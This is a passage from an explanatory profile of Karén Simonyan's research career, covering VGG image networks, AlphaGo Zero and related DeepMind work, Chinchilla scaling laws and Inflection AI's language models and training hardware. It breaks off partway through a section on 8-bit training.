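# Karén Simonyan's technical leadership at DeepMind, Inflection AI and Microsoft AI

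## Who Karén Simonyan is, and the VGG image networks of 2014

Karén Simonyan is a machine-learning researcher who began in computer vision and moved on to game-playing programs and large language models. His best-known early work is VGG, a family of image-recognition networks that he designed with Andrew Zisserman at the University of Oxford in 2014. He later co-founded the company Inflection AI and became chief scientist of Microsoft AI, Microsoft's organisation for consumer AI products and research. His posts, in order:

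- Until 2014: doctoral student, then postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, in the Visual Geometry Group (the "VGG" of the networks' name).
- By 2014: co-founder of the start-up Vision Factory, with Zisserman and Max Jaderberg. The University of Oxford described its aim as the visual recognition of objects, actions and text in real-world surroundings. In October 2014 Google bought it for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as Dataconomy (2014) reported.
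- 2014 to 2022: researcher at DeepMind, where his projects included the game-playing program AlphaZero and the language model Chinchilla. Simonyan and Jaderberg joined full-time, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, while Zisserman kept a joint appointment with the university.
- 2022 to 2024: co-founder and chief scientist of Inflection AI.
- March 2024: chief scientist of Microsoft AI, a new organisation under Mustafa Suleyman, another of Inflection's founders. Microsoft (2024) announced both appointments together.
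- November 2025: chief scientist of Microsoft's new superintelligence team, as Fortune (2025) reported. Suleyman led the team at its launch, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). By August 2026 its leader was Ali Farhadi, whom Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, interviewed.

### Networks, training and the ImageNet challenge

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts, and the number of parameters measures the network's size. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error of each output, and works backwards through the layers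 to find how a small change in each parameter would change that error. This backward step is called back-propagation, and the list of numbers it produces is called the gradient. The computer then changes every parameter slightly to lower the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Researchers count this arithmetic in FLOPs, which are floating-point operations such as a multiplication or an addition, and usually measure a training run's compute by its total FLOPs. Most of the work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of these operations in parallel. Researchers compare finished networks using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers. Most of Simonyan's work since 2020 concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

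His Oxford work used convolutional networks, which detect patterns in an image by sliding small filters over it. Each filter is a grid of weights whose output is large where the pixels beneath it match its pattern. A filter's outputs form a new grid, called a channel, and the next layer's filters slide over all the channels together.

The main benchmark for such networks was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest on photographs from 1,000 classes. Its chief score was the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network that had an error of 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.1%. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) attributed the sudden interest in these networks to much larger training sets, fast GPU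 code and better ways to keep a network from memorising its examples. They also complained that researchers had little insight into how the networks worked and so could design better ones only by trial and error.

### Saliency maps, 2013

Simonyan worked on that problem before he worked on depth. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of a given photograph matter most to the score of a given class, say "dog". For a linear model the answer is immediate. If the score is S = w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values, then the size of each weight in w is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

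w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I = I₀.

A saliency map shows the size of these derivatives at each pixel. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map uses the largest in size. Computing the map takes a single backward pass, as in training, but the derivatives are with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. The paper cites earlier work that used a similar technique with another kind of classifier.

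The group then used the maps to find objects. In the localisation part of the ImageNet challenge, an entrant must name the object and draw a box around it. Simonyan and his co-authors treated the most salient 5% of pixels as probable object and the least salient 30% as probable background. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-segmentation program to classify the remaining pixels. Their 2013 entry had an error of 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on images with the boxes already drawn, while the Oxford network had trained only on class labels. The group's 2012 entry, which used boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

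The later record of such maps is mixed. In the 2014 contest, a team from the Korean institute KAIST used the same saliency method to locate objects and had a localization error of 76.1%, although its classification error was only 16.0%, according to ImageNet's official tables. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided back-propagation, a popular refinement, barely changed, so they could not have depended much on what the network had learned. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues made barely noticeable changes to images that rearranged the map without changing the predicted class. A gradient map is decent evidence of which pixels the score is sensitive to at one exact image, but weak evidence of why the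 network produced its answer.

### The depth experiment

By 2014 competitors had improved on the 2012 network in several ways, such as using smaller filters in the first layer. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tried to measure the effect of depth, meaning the number of layers that contain weights, while keeping the rest of the design fixed.

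All their networks take a 224 × 224 pixel image and pass it through convolutional layers whose filters are 3 × 3 pixels, the smallest size that can distinguish left from right and up from down. At five points, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the grid's width and height. The first layer has 64 channels, and the number doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the result into 1,000 class scores. The shallowest network, A, has 11 layers and the deepest, E, has 19.

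Small filters made the extra depth practical. Each output of a single 3 × 3 layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the input. Each further layer extends that patch by one pixel on every side, so a stack of three covers a 7 × 7 patch, the same as one layer of 7 × 7 filters. With C channels going in and C coming out, a 3 × 3 layer needs 3 × 3 × C × C = 9C² weights, so three need 27C². One 7 × 7 layer needs 49C², or 81% more. With 512 channels, the three small layers need about 7.1 million weights and the 7 × 7 layer about 12.8 million. The stack also applies the non-linear function three times instead of once, which lets it represent more complicated patterns.

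Simonyan and Zisserman tested this by replacing each pair of 3 × 3 layers in the 13-layer network B with one 5 × 5 layer, which covers the same area. The shallower network's top-1 error (the share of images for which its best guess is wrong) was 7% higher than B's.

The main comparison is below. All errors are on the 50,000 validation images, after training and testing at one fixed image size.

| Network | Layers with weights | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
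|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 133 | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| B | 13 | 133 | 28.7% | 9.9% |
| C (three of its layers use 1 × 1 filters) | 16 | 134 | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| D | 16 | 138 | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| E | 19 | 144 | 27.3% | 9.0% |

Depth helps up to 16 layers but not beyond. Network E is slightly worse than D here. When the pair trained both on images of varying size, E had an error of 25.5% against D's 25.6%, which is no real gain for three more layers. Networks C and D have equal depth, yet D is better by more than a point, so added layers help more when their filters cover an area rather than a single position.

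The table does not compare networks of different depths at the same amount of computation, and Simonyan and Zisserman did not present it that way.

The parameter count rises by only 8% from A to E, but the number of operations needed to process one image grows about two and a half times, from 7.6 billion to 19.7 billion, according to MMClassification, an open-source library of image classifiers. Some of the gain may come from that extra computation.

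Depth also made training harder. With badly chosen random starting values, the gradient in a deep network becomes unstable and learning stalls. Simonyan and Zisserman therefore trained network A first and copied its first four convolutional layers and its three fully connected layers into the deeper networks as a starting point. After submitting the paper, they found that a better method of choosing the random values made this step unnecessary.

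Training each network took two to three weeks on four GPUs and ran for 370,000 steps of 256 images each. MMClassification lists the 16-layer network at 15.5 billion operations per image, counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation, so a forward pass takes about 31 billion FLOPs. A backward pass takes around twice as much compute, which gives a rough estimate of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the whole training run.

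### The 2014 challenge

Inflection AI wrote in its biography of Simonyan that he designed VGGNet at Oxford and "won the prestigious ImageNet Challenge". The official results support the claim of a win for only one task. The 2014 challenge had a detection contest and a combined classification and localisation contest (ImageNet, 2014), and the organisers ranked entries on each measure separately.

Simonyan's VGG team came first in localisation, which involves drawing boxes around objects, with an error of 25.3% against 26.4% for GoogLeNet, Google's entry. It came second in classification, which involves naming the objects and was the task used in the depth experiment, with 7.3% against GoogLeNet's 6.7%. The team does not appear in the detection tables. Cherwell's phrase in 2014, "one of the winning systems", was closer to the facts, although the newspaper credited the system to Vision Factory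 and the team's research paper presents it as the work of the Oxford group.

For localisation, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced the final layer of the 16-layer network with one that outputs the centre, width and height of a box for each class. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. They borrowed most of the procedure from the 2013 winner and left out some of its refinements, but the error still fell from 29.9% to 25.3%. They attributed the improvement to the deeper network.

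The classification result was closer than the ranking suggests. GoogLeNet won when both teams averaged the outputs of seven networks, but VGG's best single network had an error of 7.0%, compared with 7.9% for GoogLeNet's. After the deadline, Simonyan and Zisserman reached 6.8% with only two networks. Those later figures are good evidence for the VGG design.

The paper lists Simonyan as the first of two authors and does not state who did what, so it supports only the claim that he co-designed the networks.

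### The cost of the design, and its use since

The 16-layer network has 138 million parameters, which take up more than half a gigabyte at four bytes each. Most of them are in the fully connected layers. Five halvings reduce the 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels, and the first fully connected layer links each of those 25,088 numbers to 4,096 outputs. That layer holds 103 million weights, about three quarters of the total. The thirteen convolutional layers together hold only around 15 million, but they account for nearly all the arithmetic because each filter runs at every position of the image. Since the convolutional layers hold so few of the parameters, the total hardly changes between the 11-layer and 19-layer networks.

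Residual networks removed the limit on depth a year later. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one even on its training images, so the cause was difficulty in training, not overfitting. They added skip connections, which add a block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so that training only has to find the correction F(x). This let them train networks of 152 layers. They mostly kept VGG's 3 × 3 filters but dropped its large fully connected layers, and their 34-layer network needed less than a fifth of the arithmetic of VGG's 19-layer one.

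VGG is now used mainly as a ready-made component and a point of comparison. Simonyan and Zisserman publicly released their two best networks, and MMClassification still offers trained versions at four depths. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (La Quang, Ugail and colleagues, 2026), a study of how networks change during training, includes the 16-layer network as its example of a deep design without skip connections. The network reached 63.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, while residual networks with 50 and 101 layers reached 54.1% and 49.1%. The researchers trained each network only once and did not tune the training for accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about which design is better.

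## DeepMind, 2014–2022: game-playing programs and large language models

At DeepMind, Simonyan began working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labelled examples. Some of his DeepMind papers have dozens of authors, so author order and contribution statements are better evidence of his role than a project's fame.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go is a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors, and Simonyan is not one of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all 20 names in its references.

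He had a central part in its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Nature, 2017). Simonyan is third of the 17 authors and one of three equal first contributors. The paper's contribution statement, the clearest record of his own technical work at DeepMind, credits him and six others with designing and implementing the reinforcement learning algorithm. It does not list him for the search, program evaluation, project management or writing.

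The algorithm repeats a cycle:

1. **Prediction.** A single convolutional network with parameters θ takes a board position s and outputs two things: a list p of probabilities, one per possible move, and a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations 1,600 times. Each exploration follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program averages the resulting v into the score of every move on the path.
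3. **Improved move probabilities.** After the search, the program counts how often it explored each move from the current position. These counts give a new list of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's first guess p.
4. **Self-play.** The program plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves from π. It stores every position with its π and with the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
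5. **Training.** The computer adjusts θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over the self-play.

In step 2, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier visits, the sum runs over all moves b from the position, and k is a constant. At first the search favours moves with a high P. As visits to a move accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q.

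The loss function, which training makes as small as possible, is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third, weighted by c = 0.0001, penalises large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting. Training uses no human labels, because the search supplies the target for p and the finished game supplies the target for v. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

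The search remained important after training. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network, playing the most probable move without search, had a rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

Silver and colleagues trained the program twice, each time from random parameters. The networks consisted of residual blocks, which are groups of layers with skip connections.

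| Network | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 40 blocks | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |

The smaller network had already overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of training without human games, because the network design had changed too. In a separate test, switching to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two older networks into one added about 600 more. A better comparison used the same design for two players and trained one on human games. The player trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within 24 hours.

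### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm, without the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used rotated and mirrored copies of each position, which is valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns move only forward. It had also allowed only for wins and losses, not draws. AlphaZero dropped the copies and accounted for draws. It also dropped the 55% test and the tuning of search settings for each game. In its first match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 at one minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in Science in 2018. With three hours per player and 15 extra seconds a move, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. The chess training took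 nine hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games.

AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator to work out the position after each move in its search. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the simulator in the search with a network that takes an internal summary of the position and a proposed move, and predicts the next summary and any reward. The summary need not resemble a real board, since training checks only the predicted moves, results and rewards. MuZero still played its training games under the real rules and received the list of legal moves for the current position. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. Extra search helped much less in Atari than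 in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. One of the older Atari programs it beat, LASER, came from a 2019 paper by Simon Schmitt, Matteo Hessel and Simonyan.

Simonyan's recorded role in AlphaZero and MuZero is smaller. He is 12th of 13 authors on both AlphaZero papers. The Science paper's contribution statement credits four others with designing the algorithm, and lists Simonyan among seven people who gave advice and among those who ran experiments or analysed data. He is fourth of 12 authors on the MuZero paper, but is not one of its equal contributors, who are Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Hubert and Silver.

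When Simonyan joined Microsoft in 2024, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he had "led the development" of breakthroughs including AlphaZero. The AlphaZero paper's contribution statement does not support that claim. The description would fit AlphaGo Zero better, though Simonyan was one of seven designers of that program.

### The Large Scale Deep Learning team

According to his biography at Inflection AI, Simonyan was a Principal Scientist at DeepMind, where he "built and led the Large Scale Deep Learning team", which developed large models of real-world data. The biography gives no dates or members for the team. It also credits him with a "key role" in AlphaZero and four other projects:

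- **WaveNet (2016)** generates speech by producing the sound wave one sample at a time. He was fourth of nine authors.
- **BigGAN (2018)** generates images by training one network to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from photographs. He was last of three authors.
- **AlphaFold** predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. He was 13th of 19 authors on the 2020 Nature paper about the first version. He is not an author of the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, the far more accurate version that made the project famous.
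- **Flamingo (2022)** answers questions about images and video by connecting an image network to a language model. He was last of 27 authors, directly after his Oxford supervisor Zisserman.

In machine learning papers, the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised the work. Simonyan is the last author on BigGAN and Flamingo, which is consistent with the claim that he led a team but does not confirm it.

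### Gopher and the 6ND estimate

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, DeepMind's first very large language model. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. It is a transformer, a network in which each token's representation draws on those of the tokens before it. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks for which there were comparable results. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and fact-checking and smaller in mathematics and logic.

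Simonyan is listed 35th among 80 authors on the Gopher paper. The contribution list names him as one of nine research advisors and as a contributor to two lines of work on more efficient models. It does not list him among the six people who designed the model and its training. The first line of work covered distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, and warm starting, which means training a large model starting from the parameters of a smaller one. He and Zisserman had used a method similar to warm starting to train VGG. The second was sparse training, in which most of the parameters are zero. He had published on sparse convolutional networks in 2019 with Erich Elsen, who also worked on both lines for Gopher.

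A simple rule gives the compute of such a training run. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, at twice the cost, adds 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For Gopher, this gives 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. A later DeepMind paper put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. Rae and colleagues reported 6.31 × 10²³, which includes recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The rule is accurate enough to compare training runs, but it can miss a fifth of the operations the chips performed.

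### Chinchilla

The rule also shows that, with a fixed budget, a laboratory can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. A scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs, can predict which model will have the lower loss. A model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Laboratories followed this advice and trained most of the large models of 2020 and 2021 on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

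In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested earlier advice on how to split computing power between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. Simonyan is 18th of the paper's 22 authors and not one of the four equal contributors.

The researchers trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found which size reached the lowest loss, then fitted a curve through those sizes.

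They chose nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Within each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that total compute stayed the same. Plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and those to the right were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the best model size for that budget.

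**A formula for the loss.** They fitted all the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of too few tokens. Since C = 6ND fixes D once N is chosen, setting the derivative of L to zero gives the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

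The best N therefore grows as C^a, with a = β/(α+β), and the best D grows as C^b, with b = α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

| Estimate | a (parameters) | b (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula for the loss | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Parameters and tokens should therefore grow together. With ten times the compute, each should rise by a factor of about 3.2.

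Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Training works best if this rate falls gradually and reaches its minimum near the end of the run. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every run and judged shorter runs by readings taken partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

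The estimates implied that Gopher was several times too large for the compute used to train it, and that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule puts Chinchilla's training compute at 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, close to Gopher's.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
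|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

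This was a single comparison, and the models differed in more than size and amount of training data. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes), a slightly different tokeniser and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. Some of the gain may come from those changes. But Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every test at a quarter of the size, which is strong evidence that Gopher was trained on too little text.

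### The corrected fit

The third method contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI noted that the published formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart in the original paper. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again.

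| | E | A | α | B | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.454 |
| Corrected fit | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.513 |

The original range of uncertainty for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was another warning sign, because a range that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper made the published formula even less accurate.

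The corrected formula still supports the main finding. It gives about 20 tokens per parameter and nearly equal growth in parameters and tokens, in agreement with the first two methods. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too few tokens for its size. Gopher's limited number of parameters adds 0.05 to its predicted loss, while its limited number of tokens adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, the two terms are about 0.08 each, and the total is lower.

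The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies less generally than the finding about growth. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the second method's parabolas. The ratio also minimises only the loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run once many people use it.

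### Routed language models

A month before the Chinchilla paper, many of the same researchers published *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), with Simonyan as the last of 26 authors. Routed models, now usually known as mixtures of experts, contain many interchangeable sub-networks, the experts, and send each token through only one or a few of them. They can therefore have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token. Clark and colleagues trained 168 models and found that routing helped at every size they tried. A model that used 5 million parameters per token, with 128 experts to choose from, matched an ordinary model with 55 million. But the benefit shrank as models grew, and they recommended routing for models that use up to 1.3 billion parameters per token. They calculated that their best routing method would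 stop helping at about 900 billion. However, they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this may have led them to underestimate the benefit of routing. Clark and colleagues also expected the limit to rise with more training data.

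## Inflection AI, 2022–2024: the Inflection-1 and Inflection-2 training runs

In March 2022 Simonyan founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Greylock, the venture capital firm where Suleyman and Hoffman were partners, announced Inflection as a consumer company whose products would let people talk to computers in ordinary language. Simonyan became chief scientist and Suleyman chief executive, while Hoffman kept his full-time job at Greylock.

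Several early employees had also worked at DeepMind. Heinrich Küttler came from Meta and Joe Fenton from Google, but both had earlier been Suleyman's colleagues at DeepMind, NBC Miami reported. Jordan Hoffmann, the first author of the Chinchilla paper, also worked at Inflection, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI gets a new London hub*. So did Rewon Child and Maarten Bosma, both formerly of Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder says his latest LLM Inflection-2 is the second best*. Inflection still had only about 30 employees in May 2023, Konrad reported in the Forbes article *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*.

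Simonyan is not known to have explained any of his technical choices at Inflection in an interview, talk or post. The company's technical memo on Inflection-1 lists no individual authors, and the suggested citation in its Inflection-2 post gives the author as "Inflection AI". Neither has a contribution statement like those in the DeepMind papers. As chief scientist, Simonyan presumably had a large say in both training runs, but the published results are evidence of his team's work rather than his individual contribution.

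### Pi, the product behind the models

Inflection built its models for Pi ("personal intelligence"), a free chatbot it launched in May 2023. The company meant Pi to be a sympathetic listener, and Pi often answered a question with one of its own. According to Konrad, it could remember 100 turns of conversation but would not write code or answer specific mathematical questions. Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Pi was more constrained and, he hoped, a little safer because the company had not designed it for generality.

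Inflection trained its own model, though a company with a product this narrow could have rented one. It gave its reason in *Inflection-1: Pi's Best-in-Class LLM* (2023): it believed that pre-training mattered as much as fine-tuning for the product's quality and safety. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a broad body of text. Fine-tuning is the further training that shapes how the model behaves. Inflection did all of this work in-house, from collecting the data to designing the model and running the hardware.

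### Inflection-1

The main source on the first model is Inflection AI's seven-page technical memo, *Inflection-1*, dated 22 June 2023. Inflection trained the model on "thousands" of H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs.

The memo mostly compares Inflection-1 with models in the same "compute class", Inflection's term for a group of models trained with a comparable number of FLOPs. This class contained every model trained with no more compute than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Inflection put that limit at about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3 and 3 × 10²⁴ for the limit.

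The table gives some of the memo's scores, in per cent. LLaMA is a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A dash means the memo gives no score.

| Test | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Chinchilla | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.7 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory) | 29.8 | – | 21.2 | 16.6 | 23.8 |
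| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 88.9 | – | – | 82.3 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 57.1 | 56.6 | – | 50.9 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings of short passages) | 84.3 | – | 83.4 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 83.3 | 81.6 | 85.1 | – | – |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 26.2 | – | 23.7 |

Inflection's claim that its model was the best in its class is fair for most of the tests, and the model's leads in factual recall and reading comprehension are large. But PaLM was ahead on WinoGrande, and GPT-3.5 was ahead by almost 13 points on HumanEval. Inflection acknowledged that loss to GPT-3.5 and said it had done no work on programming because its products did not need it. The claim to have beaten GPT-3.5 overall rests on only four tests. One was a version of HellaSwag with ten worked examples in the prompt, on which Inflection's model scored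 85.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 85.5%.

The compute class was also very wide, as Chinchilla's training used only about a fifth of the compute limit. OpenAI had not published the training compute of GPT-3.5, so Inflection guessed that the model belonged in the class.

The memo does not give Inflection-1's own compute either. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (March 2024) put it at about 4% of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs (cited in Jurkovic, *Inflection AI is a major AGI lab*, 2023). Together these numbers give roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOPs for Inflection-1, about 40% more than Chinchilla and well under half of PaLM. If the estimate is right, extra compute may explain some of Inflection-1's lead over Chinchilla but none of its lead over PaLM.

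Better data, a better design or a better training procedure could explain the rest. Inflection kept all three secret, along with the number of parameters and tokens, so outsiders could not calculate the ratio of tokens to parameters and check whether the team followed the Chinchilla result.

### The H100 cluster

Five days after the memo, Inflection announced a result on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a computer system completes a standard training task. A cluster of 3,584 H100 GPUs completed the language-model task, which is based on GPT-3, in under 11 minutes. This was the fastest result on that test, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023). Nvidia described the cluster as co-developed by Inflection and operated by CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs.

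The task covers only a small part of GPT-3's training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in its fastest mode for ordinary training, so 3,584 of them can perform at most 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs in 11 minutes, or 1.5% of what GPT-3 needed. The result is good evidence that the engineers could make thousands of GPUs work together efficiently, which is one of the hard parts of a large training run, but it isn't evidence about the quality of Inflection's models.

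The same week, Inflection announced a $1.3 billion funding round and plans for a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100s, according to insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023). Microsoft and Nvidia were among the lead investors.

### Inflection-2 and 8-bit training

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), posted on 22 November, gives more detail about the hardware than the earlier memo. The company trained the model on 5,000 H100s in "fp8 mixed precision", using about 10²⁵ FLOPs. This is 17 times the compute used for Chinchilla and, by the estimate above, about 12 times that used for Inflection-1.

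Fp8 is a format that stores a fractional number in 8 bits, as a sign, a power of two and a few leading digits. Large training runs usually used 16 bits per number, so fp8 halves the memory needed for each number and the amount of data the chip moves. The H100 also has circuits built for fp8 arithmetic, which work twice as fast as its 16-bit circuits, according to engineers at the translation company DeepL.

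Fp8 is less accurate than formats with more bits because eight bits allow only 256 different patterns. In one common fp8 format, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Introl's *FP8 Training Infrastructure* describes two resulting errors: overflow, when a value is too large for the format, and underflow, when a value is so small that it becomes zero. A gradient of 0.0005, for example, would become zero and contribute nothing to the parameter's update.

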